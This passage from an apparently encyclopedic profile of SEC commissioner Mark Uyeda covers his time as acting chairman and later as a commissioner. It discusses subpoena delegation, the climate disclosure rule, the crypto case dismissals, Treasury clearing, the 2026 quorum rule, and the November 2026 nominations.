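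Piwowar had taken a smaller step in February 2017, when Uyeda was working for him. He stopped the director from sharing the power with other officers but let the director keep it. Morrison Foerster credits the 2017 decision to the commissioners, but MLex's *SEC's Piwowar didn't overstep authority as acting chairman, review finds* (2017) reported that Piwowar acted without his Democratic colleague. MLex's account is more plausible, because there were only two commissioners at the time and a chairman can decide which staff use a delegated power. The SEC inspector general's *Review of Certain Actions Taken by Commissioner Michael Piwowar as Acting Chairman* (Hoecker, 2017) did not find that he had broken the law. The SEC reversed the step in February 2021, according to Pryor Cashman's *SEC Rescinds Enforcement Director's Authority to Issue Formal Orders of Investigation*. Uyeda went further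 by removing the delegation itself, which required a vote, and a later chairman would need another vote to restore it.

Investigators now have to send the commissioners a memo explaining why an investigation warrants subpoenas. Cooley PubCo's *SEC approval needed for formal orders of investigation* (2025) reported that an SEC spokesperson defended the change on the grounds that the enforcement division had worked for 40 years without the delegated power. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warned in *SEC rescinds delegation of authority to Director of Enforcement* (2025) that investigations would take longer. The two claims are compatible. Morrison Foerster calculated that the SEC brought about 610 cases a year in the decade before the 2009 delegation and about 769 a year in the decade after it. The agency's budget and enforcement staff also grew, as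 the firm noted, so the figures can't show how much of the increase came from the delegation.

The larger effect is probably on who decides what to investigate. In Bloomberg Law's *SEC Enforcement Director Loses Obama-Era Subpoena Authority*, Steven Peikin, a former co-director of enforcement, said that the Commission had generally deferred to the staff on what to investigate for 15 years and that the change moved away from that. Under the delegation, the staff could investigate for years before the commissioners voted on whether to sue. Now a majority of commissioners can refuse subpoenas at the start, usually out of public view. The law firm Patterson Belknap expected closer political oversight of investigations. Three weeks before the vote, Trump had signed an executive order asserting presidential supervision over traditionally independent agencies, including the SEC.

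### The climate and short-selling rules

The SEC adopted its climate disclosure rule on 6 March 2024 by a 3–2 vote. The rule required public companies to describe climate risks likely to have a material effect on them, and to report some of the costs of severe weather in their financial statements. Larger companies also had to disclose greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they bought, if those were material. The majority had dropped a proposed requirement to report emissions from suppliers and customers.

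The changes did not satisfy Uyeda. In his dissent, he called the rule a climate regulation issued under the SEC's seal and argued that the agency was going beyond its job of regulating securities. The dispute over materiality from his confirmation hearing now concerned a specific rule. Supporters could reply that the main requirements applied only to material information, so his stronger objection was to giving climate change its own detailed set of rules when other business risks had none.

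States and business groups challenged the SEC's climate disclosure rule, and the cases went to the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit. The SEC suspended the rule while defending it in court. On 11 February 2025 Uyeda told the staff to ask the court not to schedule the case for argument, to give the SEC time to decide what to do next. He pointed out that two of the three remaining commissioners had voted against the rule, and he again questioned whether the SEC had the authority to adopt it. Crenshaw objected that he had acted unilaterally, which was true, although asking for more time did not change the SEC's legal position.

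The Commission voted on 27 March 2025 to stop defending its climate disclosure rule in court, but the vote did not repeal the rule. An agency generally has to repeal a rule by the same process it used to adopt it. Crenshaw, the Democratic commissioner, cited a Supreme Court decision on this point in *Statement by Commissioner Crenshaw Regarding Climate-Related Disclosures Rule Litigation* and accused the majority of "hoping to let someone else do their dirty work". A court ruling against the rule would have spared the SEC the need to justify a repeal.

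In September 2025 the court instead put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through public comment or resumed defending it. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule, using the process Crenshaw had said the law required. Uyeda's two decisions in early 2025 kept the rule from taking effect but left it unrepealed for more than a year.

Large investment managers were due to file their first reports on short positions, which are bets that a share price will fall, by 14 February 2025. One week before the deadline, the SEC, under Uyeda, postponed it to 17 February 2026 after firms complained of ambiguities and technical problems.

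### Staff and offices

Uyeda appointed acting directors for several divisions, as new chairmen usually do. On 20 February the SEC replaced its Crypto Assets and Cyber Unit, which had grown to about 50 people by 2022, with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit of about 30. The new unit was to concentrate on fraud, including hacking of brokerage accounts and schemes that use artificial intelligence or crypto. In April the SEC and the Justice Department charged the founder of an AI startup with raising more than $42 million through false statements about the company's use of AI, according to White & Case's *SEC FY 2025 Review*.

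The SEC also offered staff $50,000 to resign or retire. By November, Covington's *SEC Focused on Fraud as Actions Markedly Declined in 2025* (2025) put staff losses over a year at about one-fifth of the workforce. Uyeda led the agency for only part of that period, and the cuts were part of a government-wide effort to shrink the civil service. However, fewer investigators and a slower process for obtaining subpoenas would both tend to reduce the number of cases.

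Uyeda's most contested personnel decision involved Jorge Tenreiro, the SEC's head of litigation, who had overseen most of its crypto cases. By early February, Uyeda had moved him to the information technology department, which people at the agency saw as a demeaning demotion, according to Protess, Fuller and colleagues (2025) in *The New York Times*. A chairman has the power to reassign staff, but it is unclear what work an experienced litigator was supposed to do there.

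### The crypto cases

Under Uyeda, the SEC dismissed its case against Coinbase in February and one against the trading firm Cumberland in March. In February it also paused its case against Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and late that month it asked a judge to pause its fraud case against Justin Sun, the founder of the crypto platform Tron. Some of the best-known decisions on crypto lawsuits, including the dismissal of the Binance case on 29 May, came after Atkins had replaced Uyeda as chairman.

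In March the head of Ripple, another crypto company, announced that the SEC would drop its appeal in a case dating from Trump's first term. A judge had rejected some of the SEC's claims but ordered Ripple to pay $125 million for other violations. The SEC later asked to reduce the penalty to $50 million. The judge refused, and Ripple paid in full.

The Times published its investigation of these cases on 14 December 2025, based on thousands of court records and dozens of interviews. By its count, the SEC had inherited 23 crypto cases, 21 from the Biden years and two from Trump's first term. It had eased up on 14 of them, or just over 60 percent, by dismissing them, pausing them or seeking lower penalties. It had dismissed seven outright, all from the Biden years. That was 33 percent of the Biden-era crypto cases, compared with a 4 percent dismissal rate for inherited cases against other industries.

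The difference is large, even though 21 is a small number of cases and the newspaper's definition of a crypto case affects the result. But many of the crypto cases depended on whether the tokens were securities. Once a majority of commissioners thought that most were not, those lawsuits lost their basis together. Cases against other industries did not share a single disputed theory, so one would expect a lower rate for them.

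The investigation also described the negotiations that led to the Coinbase dismissal. An official from Uyeda's office attended some of them, although the chairman's office traditionally leaves such talks to the career lawyers. The SEC first offered to pause the case, then to dismiss it while keeping the right to sue again. Coinbase refused both offers, and its chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, said the company had told the SEC to surrender or keep litigating. The SEC then dismissed the case with prejudice, which means that a later Commission can't bring the same claims again. This was a substantial concession in a case that raised an unsettled question of law, and the earlier offers suggest that the SEC under Uyeda recognized this.

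Uyeda told the Times that it was "entirely appropriate" for his staff to attend. He also said it would be wrong to continue cases based on theories the SEC might soon disavow. Crenshaw thought the agency had given the industry every advantage. Christopher Martin, a career SEC lawyer who led one of the dropped cases and then retired, called the wider retreat "a complete surrender".

Eight of the 14 cases were against defendants who formed ties to Trump or his family before the SEC eased up or shortly after. Sun had bought $75 million of tokens from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. Cumberland's parent invested nearly $100 million in Trump's media company about two months after its case ended, and said it had not received the offer to invest until then. The Times found no sign that Trump had pressed the SEC to go easy on particular firms, and no evidence that the firms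 had used money or business deals to influence their cases.

The SEC replied that it had based its decisions on law and policy, including doubts about its authority over crypto, and not on political favoritism. It added that its Republican commissioners had opposed most of these cases long before Trump took up crypto. This is a fairly strong defense for Uyeda, because he had made the same argument in dissents when he had nothing to gain from it. It is most convincing for Coinbase and Cumberland, which the SEC had accused of failing to register. It is less convincing for Sun, whom the SEC had accused of fraudulently inflating a token's price, and for Binance, where the case included claims that related companies had misled customers about their efforts to prevent manipulation. Uyeda's SEC had said it would keep pursuing fraud, and it did continue to bring cases outside crypto. Patterson Belknap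 counted actions against more than 100 people and companies in its first two months.

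## Commissioner under Paul Atkins, from April 2025

Atkins, who had brought Uyeda to the SEC in 2006, became chairman on 21 April 2025, and Uyeda returned to being an ordinary commissioner. In *IQ Interview with Mark Uyeda* (2026), published by the derivatives trade association ISDA, Uyeda said he took some actions as acting chairman, including extending the deadline for new rules on Treasury trading, to make the handover orderly.

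Uyeda no longer set the agenda, but he was in the majority for the first time under a permanent chairman. Atkins, Peirce and Uyeda could outvote Crenshaw 3–1, and they agreed on most things. A summary of the commissioners' speeches at the 2026 SEC Speaks conference, published on the legal commentary site Mondaq, described a leadership that wanted to limit disclosure to material information and keep rules close to what Congress had authorized. Uyeda had argued for both in dissent. *US SEC's Uyeda urges review of company requirements to file quarterly reports* (Roland, 2025) reported that he often floated trial balloons for Atkins. His later statements are therefore harder to interpret than his dissents, because some may have been tests of the chairman's ideas as well as his own.

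### International work and Treasury clearing

Uyeda is vice chairman of the board of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), through which national securities regulators agree on common standards. He is also vice chairman of the Corporate Governance Committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which maintains widely used principles on shareholders' rights and the duties of company boards. He began representing the SEC abroad while acting chairman, and Atkins asked him to continue, he said in a March 2026 speech to foreign banks (Uyeda (2026), in *Remarks At The Institute Of International Bankers 2026 Annual Washington Conference*).

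Atkins also put Uyeda in charge of carrying out a rule that the SEC had adopted under Gensler in December 2023. It requires members of a Treasury clearing house to put many of their Treasury trades through it. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller, so each deals with it instead of the other. If a bank buys $100 million of a Treasury bond from one firm and sells $90 million of it to another without a clearing house, it has to settle both trades in full and bear the risk that either firm fails. If both trades go through the clearing house, the bank settles only the $10 million difference. Uyeda argued that this frees cash for more trading and reduces firms' exposure to one another. He supported this rule even though he had opposed the dealer rule, another Gensler-era attempt to make the Treasury market safer.

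As acting chairman, he had pushed for a one-year delay, to 31 December 2026 for ordinary purchases and sales and to 30 June 2027 for repos (short-term loans backed by securities). By early 2026 the SEC had approved two more clearing houses, run by CME and ICE, to compete with the existing one.

The hardest remaining question was how many trades to exempt. In March 2026 the SEC asked for comments on a request to exempt trades made entirely outside the United States. For example, a London bank that belongs to a US clearing house might sell Treasuries to a fund in Tokyo. Under the rule the bank would have to clear that trade, even though the clearing house might be closed and its rules might not be enforceable in a Japanese court. Those are good practical reasons for an exemption, but a large loss on an uncleared trade in Tokyo could still weaken a bank that owes money to the clearing house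 in New York. Uyeda did not commit himself on the request. On a separate exemption, for trades between companies in the same group, he said the staff were looking for a way to widen it without creating a significant loophole.

The speech also covered foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. Many of them can follow lighter SEC rules, on the assumption that their home countries require similar disclosures. In June 2025 the SEC asked whether too many companies qualified. Uyeda did not want foreign companies to repeat information they already publish at home, but he also did not want them to have an advantage over American competitors. Some of the 80 or so letters the SEC received suggested a narrower alternative, filling particular gaps in disclosure without changing the definition of a qualifying company. Uyeda mentioned this option without taking a position on it.

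### Half-yearly reports and tokenized securities

In December 2025 Uyeda called on the SEC to consider letting public companies file financial reports twice a year instead of every quarter. According to Roland, he argued that this would save companies time and money and let them take a longer view. Atkins has since gone ahead with a formal proposal.

The main objection is that investors would go longer without reliable figures. Andrew Behar, who runs the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow, warned in *A one-person quorum* (2026) that undisclosed risks tend to "surface all at once". Uyeda had made a related point in his speech to the foreign banks, that gaps in what investors know can add to risk and make capital more expensive. He was arguing for better disclosure by foreign companies, but the reasoning applies to American ones too. He could reply that the SEC does not require most foreign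 companies to file quarterly reports, so the change would remove one of their advantages. That would settle the question of fairness between companies, but investors would still be worse informed for part of the year.

Uyeda set out an approach to crypto in a February 2026 speech that dealt partly with tokenization, which means recording ownership of a share or bond as a token on a blockchain. He said the SEC should "neither … bless every new innovation nor … resist change reflexively", according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda addresses Treasury clearing and tokenization*. He said it should adapt the law by using its powers to define terms and grant exemptions. Atkins was then developing an "innovation exemption" as part of his effort to move securities markets onto blockchains (Atkins, in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Commission’s Return to Its Core Mission*).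 Uyeda issued a statement about the exemption on 17 September 2026, according to Newsroom America.

An exemption of this kind can leave investors in a tokenized share with less protection than investors in the ordinary share. It is also somewhat at odds with Uyeda's dissent on the dealer rule, where he accused the majority of using its power to define a term to go beyond what Congress intended. But the dealer rule would have put new duties on firms, while an exemption lifts existing ones, and the securities laws expressly let the SEC grant exemptions. His February argument is therefore stronger when it relies on exemptions than when it relies on definitions.

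The SEC issued proposals in quick succession in the autumn of 2026, and Uyeda published statements on many of them. In September it proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which gives shareholders the right to put resolutions in a company's proxy materials. The proposal went further than the staff guidance of February 2025, which had only made such resolutions easier to exclude, but it followed the public process that Uyeda had long said important changes should go through. Behar called the plan part of a wider effort to silence investors. On 20 November Uyeda issued a statement on a proposal to change the governance and funding of the Consolidated Audit Trail, which regulators use to track trading across US markets, according to Newsroom America's *SEC's Uyeda Issues Statement on Proposal to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail Governance* (2026).

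### Artificial intelligence

Uyeda gave his clearest account of how the SEC should treat AI while he was acting chairman, in a keynote address at an SEC roundtable on AI in finance on 27 March 2025. According to Charltons Quantum, a legal news site, he compared AI with earlier technologies that markets had absorbed, such as the stock ticker and the telephone. He wanted "technology-neutral" regulation, in which the same duties apply whatever tools a firm uses. Coinlive, a crypto news site, reported that he argued detailed rules for one technology soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking compliance.

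This approach works well when an existing duty already covers the conduct. For example, the SEC can sue over a false claim about AI under ordinary fraud law. It works less well for trading apps that fall into the gap in Regulation Best Interest that the SEC left open when it withdrew the predictive data analytics proposal. That proposal was also close to technology-neutral in one sense, because it covered far more than AI, and Uyeda had attacked it for that breadth. He seems to use "neutral" to mean relying on existing duties where possible, rather than writing a new rule that covers every tool.

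AI appears to have been a small part of his work since then. In December 2025 he spoke at a meeting of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee where AI disclosures were on the agenda (Uyeda (2025), in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*). On 9 November 2026 he gave the opening remarks at an SEC roundtable on "machine-understandable data in the age of super intelligence" (Newsroom America's *SEC's Uyeda Opens Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026)). "Super intelligence" here is Trump's new name for AI, not a term for a system more capable than people (Alois (2026), in *SEC And AI*). The panels were to discuss how firms use AI and data that software can interpret, the risks and costs, and how the SEC could support their use. The announcements of his talks at a derivatives conference on 2 December (Newsroom America's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda to Speak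 at 2026 FIA Asia Derivatives Conference* (2026)) and to the Investor Advisory Committee on 3 December (Newsroom America's *SEC Commissioner Mark T. Uyeda to Deliver Remarks at Investor Advisory Committee* (2026)) do not mention AI.

### From four commissioners to two

Crenshaw's term had run out, and the extra time the law allowed her ended on 3 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Wall Street Regulators Set to Enter Rare GOP-Only Era* (2025). She left that month, and Trump did not replace her or Lizárraga. In July the White House said it had asked Senate Democrats to recommend candidates and had received no names.

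Better Markets (2026) credited Crenshaw as the only commissioner to point out the danger to investors in several of the majority's decisions. One of these decisions allowed public companies to make shareholders take complaints to private arbitration, which prevents class action lawsuits. After she left, nobody on the Commission was likely to write that kind of dissent. Uyeda's own dissent on the dealer rule shows why such dissents matter.

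Peirce left on 2 October 2026 to teach law at Regent University in Virginia. Her term had ended in June 2025, but she too had stayed on. Like Uyeda, she had once been Atkins's counsel, so for nine months the Commission consisted of Atkins and two of his former aides. In their *Statement on Departure of Commissioner Hester Peirce* (2026), Atkins and Uyeda, the two remaining commissioners, praised her long campaign for clearer crypto rules.

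*Low Tide at the SEC* (Supple and Kernisky, 2026) explains that with only two commissioners in office, both have to agree, because a 1–1 vote fails. Uyeda therefore gained a veto he had lacked as one of three Republicans. Using it might be risky, however, because the Supreme Court had recently held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove members of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission at will. Supple and Kernisky wrote that the decision casts doubt on the protection from removal that SEC commissioners have traditionally had.

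### The quorum rule

On 30 September 2026, two days before Peirce left, the SEC changed its quorum rule. The law that created the agency does not set a quorum, so the Commission wrote its own in 1995, when it was also down to two members. That rule normally required three commissioners, or all those in office if there were fewer than three. If conflicts of interest left only two commissioners eligible to act on a matter, those two could act. The SEC's *Commission Quorum Requirement* now lets one commissioner act if conflicts disqualify all the others.

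| Commissioners in office | Disqualified | 1995 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | two can act | two can act |
| 3 | 2 | no quorum | one can act |
| 2 | none | two can act | two can act |
| 2 | 1 | no quorum | one can act |
| 1 | none | one can act | one can act |

On the day it changed the rule, the SEC also proposed to let advisers to certain funds charge performance fees of up to 20 percent of net gains. If Atkins could not take part in the final vote because he owned shares in a company that would benefit, Uyeda could adopt the proposal alone under the new rule. Under the 1995 rule, the SEC would have had to wait until Atkins sold the shares or a new commissioner arrived. Atkins could also act alone if Uyeda had the conflict, but neither can do so just because the other disagrees or stays away.

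The change allows a quorum of one only when a single commissioner is in office or free of conflicts. Some critics overstated it. Noah (2026), for example, wrote in *The SEC Just Opened the Floodgates to Fraud* that the SEC would now require a quorum of only one. Benjamin Schiffrin, director of securities policy at Better Markets, was more careful in an interview with Green (2026) for *SEC quorum rule could fast-track RIA performance fee proposal*. He doubted that the rule would change many outcomes, because Atkins and Uyeda seemed to agree on the agenda, but he thought one person should rarely act for an agency that Congress designed for five. He pointed out that the Commission had considered the same change in 1995 and declined to make it, in his view because it thought this "a bridge too far". He added that the present Commission had not explained why it disagreed.

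Uyeda answered the critics in a *Financial Times* column. According to Green, he presented the new rule as a clarification that one commissioner can be a quorum if conflicts rule out the rest. That understates the change, because the 1995 rule did not allow this and the SEC itself wrote that it had "reconsidered" its approach. Schiffrin slightly overstates what happened in 1995, when the Commission said only that it did not think the provision necessary "at that time" and did not reject the idea on principle. He is right about the SEC's explanation, though, which said that conflicts often arise and that the agency must be able to keep working, but did not discuss the risk of leaving a decision to one person.

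The SEC took no public comment because it said the rule concerns only its internal organization. James McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, criticized this in *SEC Quorum Rule* (2026). The SEC's legal position is fairly strong, because a federal appeals court upheld the 1995 rule and accepted that the SEC could define its own quorum. Still, the change is awkward for Uyeda to defend after he complained about how the staff issued Bulletin 121, because the new rule lets one commissioner adopt binding regulations.

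### The November 2026 nominations

Trump sent the Senate two nominations for the SEC on 12 November 2026, according to *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC’s empty commission seats* (Almazora, 2026). Kristin Johnson, a Democrat and law professor who had served on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission under Biden, would take Crenshaw's seat until June 2029. Steven Levine, a Republican at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, would take Peirce's until June 2030. Levine had been Uyeda's deputy chief of staff while Uyeda was acting chairman.

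If the Senate confirms both nominees, the SEC will have three Republicans, one Democrat and one empty seat. Uyeda would lose his veto, since Atkins, Levine and Johnson could outvote him, but he would probably be in the majority on most votes. A commissioner would also be much less likely to have to act alone.

Neither nominee had taken office by early December. Democrats had won control of Congress in the November elections, and Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the Trump family's crypto businesses, was due to become chair of the Senate Banking Committee in January. Any nomination still pending when the old Congress ended would normally go back to the White House, and Trump would have to resubmit it.
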